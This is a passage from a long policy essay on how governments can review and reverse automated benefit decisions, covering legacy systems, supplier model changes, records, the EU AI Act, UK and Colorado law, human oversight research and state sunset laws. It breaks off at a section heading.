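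Reversing a borderline ruling might cost less, because an office that chose one of two lawful answers may owe no refunds. It might also take longer to start, because Ana could argue only that the government had made a debatable choice, while the victims of MiDAS and Robodebt could argue in court that it had broken the law.

### Systems that officials dropped quickly

Some public bodies have reversed automated decisions without years in court. In August 2020, England's exam regulator used a statistical model to set A-level grades after exams were cancelled because of the pandemic. Nearly 40% of grades came out lower than schools had recommended. Four days later, the government let students keep the higher of the two grades, as Zinner recounts. It could act this quickly because the schools' grades were already on file for every student. Those grades were also flawed, because schools had been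 generous, and more so in some subjects than in others.

Zinner gives another example from Humboldt County, California, where software deleted 197 ballots from the count in the 2008 election. Volunteers found the error by putting all 60,000 paper ballots through an ordinary scanner, which took 65 hours. The county still had the ballots, and the official who certified the result had the authority to withdraw it.

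In 2022, Joanna Redden and colleagues published a study of 61 automated systems that public bodies in several countries had paused or cancelled. The most common reasons included doubts within government about whether a system worked, as well as lawsuits, protests and press investigations. Hackney, a London council, dropped a program that predicted which children were at risk because it hadn't produced the expected benefits. North Tyneside, in northern England, stopped using a tool that had wrongly marked some benefit claims as high risk and delayed payments. These cases suggest that public bodies can reverse a system without being forced to from outside, although a study of cancelled systems can't show how many bad ones are still running.

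In the easy cancellations, the agency had another way to reach decisions, and someone had the authority to change every affected result, or to stop using the tool, at once. Hackney's and North Tyneside's programs flagged cases for staff, who could go back to working without them. In England, the government had a second set of grades and replaced the first before most of the consequences became permanent. Michigan's director could stop new accusations just as quickly, but the agency had no second set of decisions, so staff had to go back through 62,784 cases to find out which claimants had meant to deceive it.

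## Audits and surveys of what is lost when staff, suppliers and software change

Reviewing old cases, as Michigan's staff did, works only if the office still has the five things a reviewer needs to assess an automated ruling.

| What the reviewer needs | How it disappears | What would have kept it |
|---|---|---|
| The facts as first recorded | Staff overwrite the file, or the form never asks | A dated copy of the file, with the claimant's own statements |
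| The rule then in force | A new page replaces the old one | Numbered versions with start and end dates |
| The model version, its instructions and the past cases it saw | The supplier changes or withdraws the model; staff edit the instructions; the case library grows | The exact version name, the full text the model received, and several sampled answers |
| The reasons | Nobody writes them down, and the decider leaves | A short note naming the alternatives and how close the call was |
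| The list of dependent systems | Other offices connect without telling the owner | A register, with access only for those on it |

A file that looks complete can still omit facts or contain false ones. Ana's online form had no question about whether she had to repay her brother, and Colorado's caseworkers entered fictitious data to get the right result from a faulty program. Keeping claimants' own letters next to the coded fields would help with both problems.

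A manual can also be out of date. The US Social Security Administration dropped its policy on loans of food and shelter about seven months before it revised the manual, so a reviewer who looked up the manual for March 1992 would find a policy that staff had orders to disregard. The teletype with those orders survives, so a reviewer can still work out which rule applied.

The reasons for decisions are probably the easiest thing to lose, because an office can run for years without them. In Ana's case, one line would have been enough to record the reasoning: "Regular payment, but claimant says it is a loan. Rules silent. Could go either way."

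### Old systems and the people who can read them

Government audits of old computer systems concentrate on cost and security, so they give only indirect evidence about lost explanations. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) asked 24 federal agencies to name the three old systems they most needed to modernise. GAO's *Information Technology* (2025) scores the resulting 69 systems and examines the 11 in greatest need. Those 11 were 23 to 60 years old, with a median age of 41. Someone who was 30 when the median system started running would have been 71 at the time of the audit.

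Eight of the 11 systems use outdated programming languages. The Treasury's two systems, 59 and 51 years old, run on COBOL and assembly code, which fewer and fewer people know how to maintain. The audit didn't measure missing documentation directly. Its closest evidence concerns a 30-year-old Commerce Department system, for which officials had no information about the hardware the Census Bureau was using.

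GAO also checked whether agencies had planned what would happen to each old system after its replacement. Only three of the 11 systems had a complete plan for this, five had a partial one, one had a modernisation plan that left the matter out, and two had no modernisation plan at all. Auditors care mainly because an agency may go on paying for a system it meant to retire. It also matters to anyone reviewing old rulings, because an agency that scraps the program without keeping a working copy can no longer rerun them. The 11 systems were the worst on a list of bad ones, so the proportions don't apply to federal systems in general.

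The UK government's *State of digital government review*, published in January 2025, estimated that legacy technology made up about 28% of the average central government organisation's systems, with a range of 10% to 60%. It counted a system as legacy if, for example, its supplier no longer supported it or nobody could update it. About 15% of those surveyed couldn't estimate their share, and most public bodies were only starting to build full registers of what they had.

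The position has not improved much since. In February 2026 a minister, Ian Murray, told Parliament that 28% was still the latest figure and that his department did not hold information on every department's plans for its riskiest systems, according to Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026). Murray described the 28% as a share of all public sector systems, but the review measured a narrower group. When an MP asked how much old technology the government has, a witness pointed to partial clues such as the electricity that departments' computers use, Computer Weekly reports. A government that has to rely on such clues is unlikely to have a list of the programs that read a particular income figure.

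British officials score old systems from 1 to 6 on seven criteria, including a lack of knowledge or skills. Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026) summarises the letter that accompanied these scores when the responsible department sent them to a parliamentary committee. The department asked the committee to keep the scores confidential because a list of weak systems would help attackers. That is a fair reason to withhold the systems' names, but a weaker one for withholding the total number that nobody properly understands. Even if published, the scores would only partly show how much knowledge has been lost, because they date from 2024, leave out the Ministry of Defence, and miss organisations that didn't reply.

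Age alone is weak evidence that people have forgotten why a system works as it does. The National Audit Office's *Digital transformation in government* (2023) found every front-line police force still using the Police National Computer, which dates from 1974. A system with that many daily users may be better understood than a two-year-old program whose only developer has left. Old systems make rules hard to reverse mainly because changing the systems is expensive and easy to put off. Half the respondents to the UK review said that money set aside to repair old systems was often spent on other things. Britain's driver licensing agency, for instance, had to spend some of it on implementing changes in electric vehicle policy.

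### Software that the organisation never understood

An organisation that buys its software may have little knowledge of it to lose. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) is a survey of banks, insurers and other firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. About 24% of respondents reported deep knowledge of the AI systems they had bought, compared with 77% for systems they had built, according to Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*. For bought systems, 81% relied on the supplier's assurances and the contract.

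Bought-in software made up 39% of all the AI systems in the survey. Among the systems that firms rated most important, it made up 53%, up from 35% in 2024. When the authorities asked about difficulties in governing AI, 54% of respondents cited applying the usual model checks to suppliers' models, the most common answer.

The survey is limited evidence about rulings. Firms rated their own knowledge, and nobody tested whether the 77% could explain a particular decision from three years ago. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms replied, that 105 completed the full questionnaire, and that the regulators present the results as evidence about those firms only. Many of the systems do work that involves no ruling on a customer, such as coding or IT support. No more than 9% of firms expected to let AI agents approve outcomes for customers, even counting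 plans for the coming year. That figure excludes simpler tools, such as credit scores.

Still, the gap between 24% and 77% is large, and it is consistent with DIGIT's report that only about half the firms reviewed their AI systems periodically. A contract can oblige a supplier to answer questions, but that helps only while the supplier still has the contract and the staff. In Colorado, for example, Deloitte took over code that others had written, under terms that excused it from responsibility for existing faults.

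*Rewiring the state* (2026), a report by British MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, lists public bodies' dependence on a few large suppliers as one of four barriers to better digital services. According to the UK Parliament's *Government unable to say how much it spends on digital transformation* (2026), the government agreed in October to develop a strategy to reduce that dependence, and promised a plan by the end of 2026 for a taskforce on old systems.

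### When a supplier changes or withdraws a model

If the county's program relies on a supplier's language model, the supplier can change it without telling the county. Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) came across this in *Confidently Wrong* while testing models on rules whose exceptions have exceptions. In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 got seven of 68 questions about an invented spacecraft law wrong. The researchers asked each of the seven another ten times, and the model got all 70 attempts wrong. In April, the model under the same name got about one of the 68 wrong.

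Chance can't plausibly explain that improvement, though the cause could have been a changed default setting rather than a new model. The paper's other example is less convincing because GPT-5.4's score rose from 96.6% to 100% on a 58-question insurance test, which is only two more right answers.

The change made the answers better, which weakens the case for keeping models fixed. But if the applicants had been real, some people rejected in March would have qualified in April, and a record of the model's name would not have explained why, because suppliers often sell a model under a general name that refers to whichever version is current. A useful record includes the dated version name and the settings.

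When a company withdraws a model, its customers can no longer run it at all. In March 2023 OpenAI gave users three days' notice that it would shut off Codex, a code-writing model that many published experiments had used, and restored access for researchers after they complained. It withdrew GPT-4.5 from its service for developers in July 2025, less than five months after releasing it. Google retired a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro in September 2025 after one year. Anthropic's published policy in 2025 was to give at least 60 days' notice. In November of that year it also promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. Preserved weights could allow a later rerun, but a county would need Anthropic to agree to run the model.

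Reviews tend to come later than this. When Michigan finished re-examining its fraud findings in 2017, the oldest were nearly four years old. By the time a county discovered a mistake that old, its supplier might have replaced the model several times. A reviewer could still decide Ana's case again on the facts, with a newer model or by hand, but could no longer find out whether the first ruling was a close call, or whether the old model would have answered differently if it had not been given a particular past case.

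The county can save much of this information cheaply if it does so at the time of the decision. Suppose the program would give one answer on Ana's loan six times in ten and the opposite answer the other four. If the county stores the answers from four independent tries, there is about an 84% chance that they disagree, showing that the case was borderline. With ten tries, the chance is above 99%. The county could also use an open-weight model, which it can download and keep. It would then need to keep the surrounding software and the instructions too, since moving a paragraph of the policy can change a verdict.

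### Fixed rules that a model helps to write

Simpson and colleagues propose to take the language model out of individual decisions. Their system works in four steps:

1. A language model reads the legislation and drafts its rules as structured code.
2. Experts test the draft on cases for which they have already settled the answers.
3. The system stores the approved rules as a numbered version.
4. A logic program called an SMT solver applies that version to each applicant's facts.

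The same facts and the same version of the rules always give the same answer, whatever happens to the model that wrote the draft. A reviewer could rerun an old ruling with the version in force on that date. The solver can also check whether any combination of facts would make the rules contradict each other, which is useful for nested exceptions. For example, a county might want to count regular payments from relatives unless they are loans, but still count loans that have no repayment plan.

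The system matched the expected answer in all 225 of the researchers' own test scenarios. The researchers acknowledge that this mostly shows the system follows its rules faithfully. A better test used 949 cases from LegalBench, an independent collection of legal tasks. The system was more accurate there than each of three leading models, by up to 41 percentage points on some tasks. On 20 especially hard insurance cases, however, the system and GPT-5.4 both scored 100%. The researchers work for Aethis, which is deploying the system. In a trial in British immigration work, the system prepares assessments and solicitors make the decisions.

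The proposal moves the difficult choice in borderline cases to when the rules are drafted. Simpson and colleagues say that people then deal with uncertainty deliberately, in the written rules, and can audit the result. This is an improvement if the experts notice that the law didn't settle the question. But if the drafting model treats loans as income without flagging the choice, and no test case involves a loan, that choice becomes a coded rule before anyone has applied.

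Someone also has to turn an applicant's circumstances into the facts that the solver reads. Ana promised to repay her brother once she found work, and the borderline question is whether that promise counts as a duty to repay. If a language model fills in that field, replacing the model can still change the decision even if the rules stay the same. Freezing a version also preserves its errors along with its good rules. If someone had frozen Claude's reading of the spacecraft law in March, the seven wrong answers would still be there.

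### Programs that nobody listed

In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), D. Sculley and colleagues at Google gave the name *undeclared consumers* to programs that use a model's output without its owner knowing. This happens easily when a model writes its results to a shared file or log. An engineer on another team who needs a similar number and has a deadline coming up uses the one already there. Nothing goes wrong until the owner changes the model and the other team's program starts to behave differently, without either team knowing why.

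The paper draws on experience at Google and doesn't measure how often this happens, but the conditions for it are common in government. The UK review describes public bodies connecting their systems one pair at a time because they have no standard way to do it, which leaves no single place to look up who reads which data.

An incomplete list of dependent systems makes reversing a rule look cheaper than it is. In the earlier ten-year example, a county that knows of three systems would budget 44 for a reversal. If there are actually twelve, the reversal would cost 116, more than it would save. The county might discover the other nine only halfway through, or never. If it never does, the reversal looks cheap because the unlisted systems still apply the old ruling to people.

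Sculley and colleagues recommend access controls that let a program read a system's output only after the program's owner has registered. These controls are simple to add at the start but disruptive to add later. An office without them can search its access logs, or switch the feed off briefly and wait for complaints. Neither method finds an office that copied the figures into its own database last year, and a brief interruption also misses a school-meals program that reads the file once a month.

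### Officials who leave as the software arrives

Experienced officials are often the only people who still know why a rule exists. *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) describes how American agencies are coming to rely on AI while short of such people. The federal government has laid off large numbers of staff while rapidly adopting AI, and state benefits offices have turned to AI because they can't keep up with claims. During the pandemic, state unemployment agencies received up to 33 times their normal number of claims. One state estimated that it needed at least three times as many staff, but its workforce grew by only 42%.

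One state agency claimed that its AI system had taught itself all the state's eligibility rules and cleared a huge backlog within a month. If that is accurate, no official wrote down how the system interprets an unclear rule, so a reviewer may have no text to find. An official with twenty years' experience might notice that the system was treating loans oddly, but a new hire would probably take its answers as the office's practice.

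Ho and colleagues cite federal figures for 2023 in which nearly half of all refusals of food assistance were improper or came without adequate notice, and they don't idealize the older arrangements. They propose testing people and software against the same benchmarks to see which wrongly takes benefits from more claimants, and they argue that the constitutional right to fair procedure already requires this. They don't measure how much knowledge each departing official takes with them.

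Somebody has to decide which answer the benchmark should count as right in borderline cases, or whether it should accept two. The officials who have argued over such cases are best placed to decide, which is a reason to build the benchmark before they leave. Replacing them with technical staff is also hard. The National Audit Office found in 2023 that 37% of the British government's recruitment campaigns for digital and data jobs had failed.

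### Can good records replace memory?

*Programming as Theory Building* (1985), by the computer scientist Peter Naur, argues against a version of the idea that good enough records can replace the memories of staff who leave. In Naur's view, the main product of programming is an understanding in the programmers' heads, which Naur called a theory. Someone who has it can explain how each part of the program relates to the world outside, why the part is as it is, and how best to change it. Documents convey only some of this, partly because nobody can list in advance every similarity between a future problem and the ones the program already handles.

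Naur's main example is a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a machine. A second team, assigned to extend it, received the full code, extensive documentation and advice from the original programmers. In several important cases, the team's proposed changes ignored features already built into the design and added patches that would have damaged that design. The original programmers saw the problem at once and suggested simple alternatives. Years later, after other programmers had taken over without that help, the original structure was still visible, but additions had made it useless. Naur concluded that nobody can fully rebuild a program's theory from documents, and that a new team may do better to start again. Colorado made a similar decision about its benefits program, partly because of cost.

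Naur's argument rests on a few cases from his experience and concerns changing a program. Deciding an old case again requires less knowledge. Michigan's reviewers needed evidence about whether a claimant had meant to deceive the agency, not an account of what the designers of MiDAS had been thinking. Written reasons can also outlast everyone involved, as published court judgments do. Memory can be wrong, too, and an official asked in 2030 why the county counted loans as income may sincerely give a reason that nobody thought of at the time.

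So records can provide most of what is needed to re-decide Ana's case, but removing her rule from the software without breaking something else may depend on people who know the code. An office can test its records by giving a few old files to someone who had no part in them and asking for a fresh decision. The best time to do this is while the original decider still works there and can point out what the files left out.

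## What current law requires

The European Union, the United Kingdom and Colorado have recently changed their laws on automated decisions. The duties in these laws apply either to a decision about one person or to a whole system. None of the laws requires an office to review a rule because the decision behind it was borderline.

A legal duty that covers Ana's decision helps only Ana. A duty that covers the system might lead someone to examine the county's program, but an examiner checking its security, accuracy and paperwork could easily overlook one condition about loans from relatives. Only a duty that covers the rule itself would make someone ask whether the county should keep counting such loans.

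### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Its heaviest duties concern "high-risk" systems, including those used for purposes listed in Annex III. Suppose the county were in the EU and its program counted as high-risk.

The right most useful to Ana appears in the European Commission's *Article 86*. A person seriously affected by a decision can ask the organisation that used the system to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The county would have to tell Ana that its program had counted her $200 as income, but it would not have to change the decision or write to the forty people whose cases followed hers. BEUC, a European consumer group, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that these explanations must let people challenge decisions effectively. For Ana, that would mean learning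 which past cases the program had read, but Article 86 doesn't mention past cases.

According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 72 Post-Market Monitoring by Providers*, a provider, usually the company that develops the system, must also collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime to check that it still complies with the Act. The European Commission's *Recital 155* says this monitoring should allow timely corrections and, where relevant, cover the system's interaction with other software. This is about the closest the Act comes to requiring anyone to monitor dependent systems.

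But the provider checks for compliance with the AI Act, not with benefits law. The Act's requirements address risks such as bias, inaccuracy and vulnerability to attack. A well-documented program that reliably counted every family loan as income might meet all of them. Providers also have considerable freedom in how they monitor their systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, removed the Commission's power to impose a standard monitoring plan. The Commission must instead publish guidance and a voluntary template by September 2, 2027.

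Organisations that use high-risk systems must keep the logs for at least six months, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. An office that kept its logs for only six months would have deleted most of what a review like Michigan's needs, unless another law required it to keep them longer.

The Act's remedies resemble those for a faulty product. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* lists corrective action among a provider's duties. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) defines two stronger measures. Withdrawal keeps a system off the market, and recall returns it to the provider or takes it out of service. Both measures stop a system from making more decisions but do not correct those it has already made.

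### Systems already in use

The July amendments postponed the main high-risk duties for Annex III systems by 16 months, from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. A system already in use by the new date has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards, so the delay also increases the number of exempt systems. Under the old timetable, a private company that launches a high-risk system in October 2027 would have had to comply from the first day. Now it could run the system for twenty years without complying, provided the design doesn't change significantly. Its supplier could also keep selling copies of that model.

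Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* gives December 31, 2030 as the deadline for components of certain large EU databases and other IT systems. A benefits program that started in August 2024 could still run for six years before it had to comply. In the earlier ten-year example, where one new dependent system was added each year, a wrong rule was no longer worth reversing by then.

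The exemption could discourage thorough repairs, because a company may lose the exemption if it redesigns an old system instead of continuing to patch it. It probably wouldn't discourage a small correction, such as changing how one program treats family loans.

For new systems, the Act defines a "substantial modification" as a change that the provider didn't plan for in its first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. The daily growth of a case library is a planned change, so Ana's ruling could spread to forty more claims without counting as a substantial modification.

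One amendment addresses this kind of feedback by letting organisations use sensitive personal data, under strict conditions, to look for bias, especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs. However, the provision that extends this permission to most organisations expressly does not require them to look.

The European Commission's *Article 112* also sets out a timetable for reviewing the Act. The Commission must consider changes to the lists of high-risk and banned uses every year, report on several other matters by August 2028, review the whole Act by August 2029 and assess its enforcement by August 2031. These reviews concern the law, not any particular system, and the Act stays in force if the Commission misses a date. The Commission's delegated powers, which let it change parts of the Act, last five years and then renew automatically unless the European Parliament or the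 Council, which represents national governments, objects.

### Decisions that an official signs

Article 22C of the UK's data protection law, in force since February 5, 2026, covers only significant decisions that use personal data and rely solely on automated processing. The person affected has the right to be informed about the decision, give their side, have a human intervene and contest the result (Huq, 2026, *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*).

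These safeguards don't apply if a person was meaningfully involved, even when the software strongly influenced the outcome. If a caseworker studied Ana's file and then accepted the program's recommendation, Ana would have to rely on ordinary appeals and other law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation applies under a similar condition. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, describes it as restricting significant decisions "based solely on automated processing".

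Huq proposes to fill part of the gap in British law with a rule from a 1970s dispute over schools in Tameside, near Manchester. A newly elected council wanted to keep its grammar schools, and the education secretary ordered it to adopt a scheme that would replace them. He thought the council couldn't select pupils in time because teachers were threatening not to help. But he hadn't found out whether it could do so without their help. The judge Lord Diplock held that a decision-maker must ask the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it.

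Huq argues that when officials rely heavily on an AI recommendation, those steps should include finding out whether the system is suitable and reliable. A claimant could then use one decision to challenge the authority's use of the whole system. The standard is hard for claimants to meet, because a court intervenes only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with the inquiries made, even if a further check would have been sensible. The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that this test is strict enough for AI. Huq thinks it can be, because information about a system becomes central to a rational decision once officials depend on that system.

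The county might pass even a strict version of this test. If it ran the program on fifty old files and got consistent answers, it could call the program reliable, even though the answers on family loans would be consistent only because they were all based on Ana's case.

### Colorado's replacement law

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, and Governor Jared Polis signed its replacement on May 14, 2026. The new law takes effect on January 1, 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). It drops the requirement for impact assessments, as Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) explains. It relies mainly on notices, records and individual requests.

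The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers decisions about jobs, housing, loans, insurance, education, health care and public benefits. If software materially influences a decision that goes against someone, the organisation has 30 days to explain in plain language what part the software played. The person can then ask to correct inaccurate personal data and to have a human reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable".

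The definition of human review is unusually demanding. The reviewer must have the authority to overrule the decision, be trained for the task, look at the available primary evidence, and not simply default to the software's answer. If Ana's file still contained her promise to repay, an official who met that standard would probably notice it.

The right to correct data would help her less. She could correct the amount or date of a payment, but the label "income" is a conclusion drawn from those facts. The law doesn't require anyone to correct opinions, predictions or scores, and the county could argue that the label is closer to one of those. The county also might not have to comply at all. The law lists public benefits among the decisions it covers, but it applies to "a person doing business in Colorado", which doesn't obviously describe a benefits office.

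The record-keeping rules suit old rulings better than the EU's six-month minimum does, because organisations must keep the records needed to show compliance for at least three years after a decision. Suppliers must tell their customers about updates likely to change a system's results, including changes to a model or its default settings. A county could therefore learn that its supplier had changed the model, but not whether the old version's decision had been borderline.

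The law might not cover some of the mistakes described in earlier sections. It excludes content moderation, so it wouldn't apply to a case like Meta's cartoon. It also excludes activities related to fraud-prevention technology, which might exempt a system like the one that accused people of fraud in Michigan.

Only the state's attorney general can enforce these duties. Until 2030, organisations generally get 60 days to fix a violation before enforcement, unless it was knowing or repeated. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the fiscal year in which the law takes effect, assuming the department would need less than half of one additional full-time employee.

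### What a successful appeal can change

The table compares the main duties. Each applies to a decision, a system or the law itself, and none applies to a rule that developed from earlier rulings.

| Duty | Attaches to | Trigger | Who reviews, and how often | If nobody does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU right to an explanation | One decision | A request from the person affected | Nobody; the organisation only explains | The decision stands |
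| EU monitoring after sale | The system | Sale or first use | The provider, throughout the system's life | Authorities can impose penalties, but past decisions stand |
| EU duties for older systems | The system | A significant design change or, for public authorities, the 2030 deadline | The provider, when the trigger occurs | An unchanged private system stays exempt |
| EU review of the AI Act | The law | Fixed dates | The Commission, every one to four years for most reviews | The Act continues |
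| UK Article 22C | One decision | A significant decision by software alone | A person, on request | The decision stands |
| UK duty to inquire, as Huq reads it | The system, through one decision | Heavy reliance on an AI recommendation | The authority, then a court if someone sues | The decision stands |
| Colorado's law, from 2027 | One decision | An adverse result and a request | A trained person, if commercially reasonable | The attorney general may act |

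Suppose Ana uses one of these rights and wins, and the county restores her $200 a month. The Colorado law gives her no way to make the county change its manual or reopen the forty later cases, and the four safeguards in Article 22C also concern only her own decision. In the EU, the right to an explanation doesn't entitle her to have even her own decision corrected.

She might get further with other legal routes. A court can declare a policy unlawful, as the American appeals courts did with the old rule on loans of food and shelter, and a group of claimants can sue together, as in Michigan. But both routes work best against an unlawful rule, and the county's rule on loans was one of two that the law allowed. Even a successful challenge may recover little money for past decisions, because of limits on back payments like Britain's.

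Regulators have stronger tools than claimants do. For the AI systems that the EU's AI Office supervises directly, the July amendments let the Office order a company to preserve documents, explain its system and correct a breach. They also let it close a case in return for binding promises, and reopen it if the facts change materially, the company breaks its promises or the information it gave was wrong. A benefits office could use similar grounds for reopening its own automated rulings, but it would also need to reopen them when someone wins an appeal against the same rule. If Meta had done this, the first successful appeal over the cartoon would have led someone to recheck the image bank.

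### People who cannot do the overseeing

Much of this law assumes that a person can catch the software's mistakes. Green examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty-three were laws or proposed laws, and eight were official guidance. The other ten concerned disputed American risk assessments in criminal justice and child welfare. The version of Canada's rules that Green reviewed required human intervention in federal decisions that used high-risk systems, and a person had to make the final decision. Washington State let public agencies use facial recognition for important decisions only with "meaningful human review".

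Green compared the policies with research on how people work with algorithms and found that most of it suggests people can't reliably do what the policies ask. As a result, requiring oversight makes a faulty system look safe enough to adopt, and when the system causes harm, the agency and its supplier can blame the junior official who was supposed to catch the error.

The review combines other people's experiments and appeared before agencies had much experience with language models, so it can't show how well an official would supervise a current system. Michigan fits its conclusion, because investigators there let many wrong fraud findings through. Colorado is a partial exception, because many caseworkers recognised the errors but couldn't change the code. Oversight of single decisions can therefore fail even when the overseer is right.

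Green's proposal would still allow algorithms and human involvement in high-stakes decisions, but an agency would first have to publish a written case for using an algorithm, including evidence that the algorithm suits the task and that any planned human oversight works. The agency couldn't start using the system until the public had reviewed the case and approved it through a democratic process.

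This moves the main check from individual decisions to the system itself, before anyone depends on the results and while changes are easiest to make. It would have stopped a program like Michigan's if reviewers had asked how the program would distinguish lies from mistakes. It might not have stopped the ruling on Ana's loan, because the county's rules didn't mention loans and nobody had yet raised the question. To catch rulings that form after launch, the county would also need a later check, such as new approval whenever staff turn a pattern of decisions into guidance or code.

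### Calls for a British regulator

*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published by the Joint Committee on Human Rights on September 14, 2026, calls for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator. The committee of MPs and peers wants a ban on the most dangerous uses of AI, rules for other uses according to their risk, and strong sanctions for organisations that damage human rights.

The committee found that many existing laws may apply to AI but that no single body coordinates them, so some people who suffer harm can't get redress. People often don't know that AI has affected them, and a fault can quickly harm many people. The committee also objects that large developers can pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, which often have fewer resources and are less able to spot the risks. It wants responsibility to rest with whoever is best able to prevent the harm.

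A single regulator could collect complaints about the same rule from many people and see a pattern that none of them could see alone. It could make an office reopen similar cases only if Parliament gave it that power. Making developers responsible would be less useful for a borderline ruling than for a technical fault. The supplier of the county's program may know how the software works, but only the county can decide whether a loan should count as income.

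### Cost, delay and duplicated review

Most objections to these laws concern work that organisations must do before or while making decisions. Businesses criticised Colorado's 2024 law for its broad duties to manage risk and assess impacts, according to Lathrop GPM's *Colorado enacts new law regulating automated decision making technology* (2026). A bipartisan committee of legislators then recommended the changes that became the new law. Goodwin notes that the federal government was meanwhile trying to override state AI laws.

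The EU's lawmakers reached a similar view of their own Act. Technical standards and national supervisors were late, so companies faced duties without knowing how to meet them, and the burden was heavier than expected. That is a fair reason to move a deadline, but a weaker one to permanently exempt private systems that companies launch during the extra months.

Lawmakers also softened a duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to ensure that people working with AI understood it well enough. Now they must take measures to support that understanding, but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The change saves small firms some money, but the law still depends on human overseers.

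Duplicated review is easier to fix without losing protection. The European Union will let the Commission relax some of the Act's duties for certain products where other safety laws already protect people at least as well. In Colorado, a lender that must explain a refusal under federal credit law can use the same notice to meet state law, if the notice contains what both laws require.

The objection that reviews cost too much is strongest against those that assess a whole system on paper and may never examine the rule that causes the harm. It is much weaker against a duty to look for similar cases after a successful appeal. If each of the forty claims that followed Ana's took an hour to re-decide, one official could finish them in a week, provided the county could still find them.

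## Studies of expiry dates and scheduled review

Most legal duties to review an automated decision begin with a complaint or a change to the system. If nobody complains about the county's rule on family loans and nobody redesigns its program, the rule can last indefinitely. A *sunset clause* instead ends a rule or a system on a set date unless someone decides to renew it.

Suppose a county committee has five members and needs three votes to act. Two members want to keep a rule that counts loans as income, two want to end it, and the fifth is absent. Neither side has the votes to repeal or renew the rule, so it would stay if it were permanent and end if it were due to expire this year. Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, finds the same reasoning in the first US Congress, where Elbridge Gerry warned that without an expiry date on an import tax, the president or a single house could block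 its repeal.

An expiry date can also make a rule easier to adopt. Gersen expects opponents to spend less effort fighting a three-year law, since they can wait for it to run out. Later lawmakers then have to pass it again. Similarly, a policy officer who writes "count loans until June 2028" avoids an argument now and leaves it to a successor, who will need a note of the reasons.

### Fifty years of state sunset laws

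Colorado passed the first state sunset law in 1976, after a campaign by the public-interest group Common Cause. By 1982, 36 states had one, as McMurtry reports in *Federal Sunset Proposals* (2002). Most of these laws put expiry dates on agencies and licensing boards, not on single rules. In Texas, an agency that is due to expire first evaluates itself. Staff of a sunset commission then do their own analysis, and the commission holds hearings and advises the legislature. If lawmakers don't act, the agency ends, according to the Knee Center's *There Goes the Sun* (2026).

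*The Status of Sunset in the States* (Stephens, 1982) is a Common Cause survey of the officials who ran the reviews. *Sunset Legislation in the States* (Baugus and Bose, 2015) counts more recent results in 11 states. South Carolina's figures come from *Sunset Commissions* (Center for Effective Government, 2006).

| Reviews | Number | Share ended |
|---|---|---|
| 35 states, from 1976 to about 1981 | Nearly 1,500 | Almost 20% |
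| 11 states, 2005 to 2014 | 505 | 21% |
| The same states without Ohio | 231 | 11% |
| South Carolina, 20 years to 1998 | 117 | 2% |

In the first survey, states changed about a third of the agencies they reviewed and renewed just under half with little or no change. Excluding one state that had renewed a very large number unchanged, states changed almost half and left a little over a third as they were.

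The share of reviewed agencies that were closed overstates how often a review closed one that was still operating. In 1980, Mississippi scheduled 16 agencies for review and found only one was still operating. Ohio, which reviews many small boards and temporary committees, accounts for 79 of the 104 closures in the later count. Alaska, Arizona, Connecticut and Delaware closed nothing in 48 reviews.

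Closures also became rarer. Daniels, in *Termination, Innovation and the American States*, gives totals of 271 bodies ended by 1982 and 325 by January 1989. The rate fell from about 45 a year to about eight, although some states had stopped their reviews by then and the totals come from different surveys. The Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, a summary of a 2025 study by one of its two researchers, describes a similar pattern, in which economic gains taper off about five years after a state adopts a sunset law. It suggests that the first reviews clear a backlog of weak agencies, and the survivors learn how to get through the next one. The study's main estimate, a 27% rise in output per person within ten years, is too large to take at face value, and it shrinks when the researchers leave out states without a good match.

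By 1990, 12 of the 36 states had dropped the practice. McMurtry quotes a study by Richard Kearney that lists the reasons. Reviews took too much time and money, interest groups lobbied intensively, fewer agencies closed than expected, and few members of the public took part. South Carolina's auditors recommended ending 15 programs or agencies in 20 years, and two minor agencies eventually closed. The state then decided the reviews cost more than they returned.

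Daniels reports that nearly all the states that gave up on sunset laws had legislatures with little capacity to carry out the reviews, often because their members were part-time and had few expert staff. Such legislatures were also the most likely to adopt sunset laws. A benefits office that has lost its experienced officials is in a similar position, since the loss that makes a review scheme most necessary also leaves the office least able to run one.

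Scheduled reviews can also change agencies without closing them. A third of the states in the Common Cause survey had seen agencies make improvements before a review. Baugus and Bose think that legislatures keep sunset laws mainly for bargaining, because a board that could close is more willing to make the changes lawmakers want. Texas once let its dental board lapse when the board failed to reach a compromise that legislators favoured. The threat of closure works on people with something to lose, but a coded rule usually has no staff whose jobs depend on it, so an expiry date is less likely to prompt improvements in advance. But fewer people will fight to keep the rule, and ending it costs much less than closing an agency.

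### Temporary laws in Congress and in Europe

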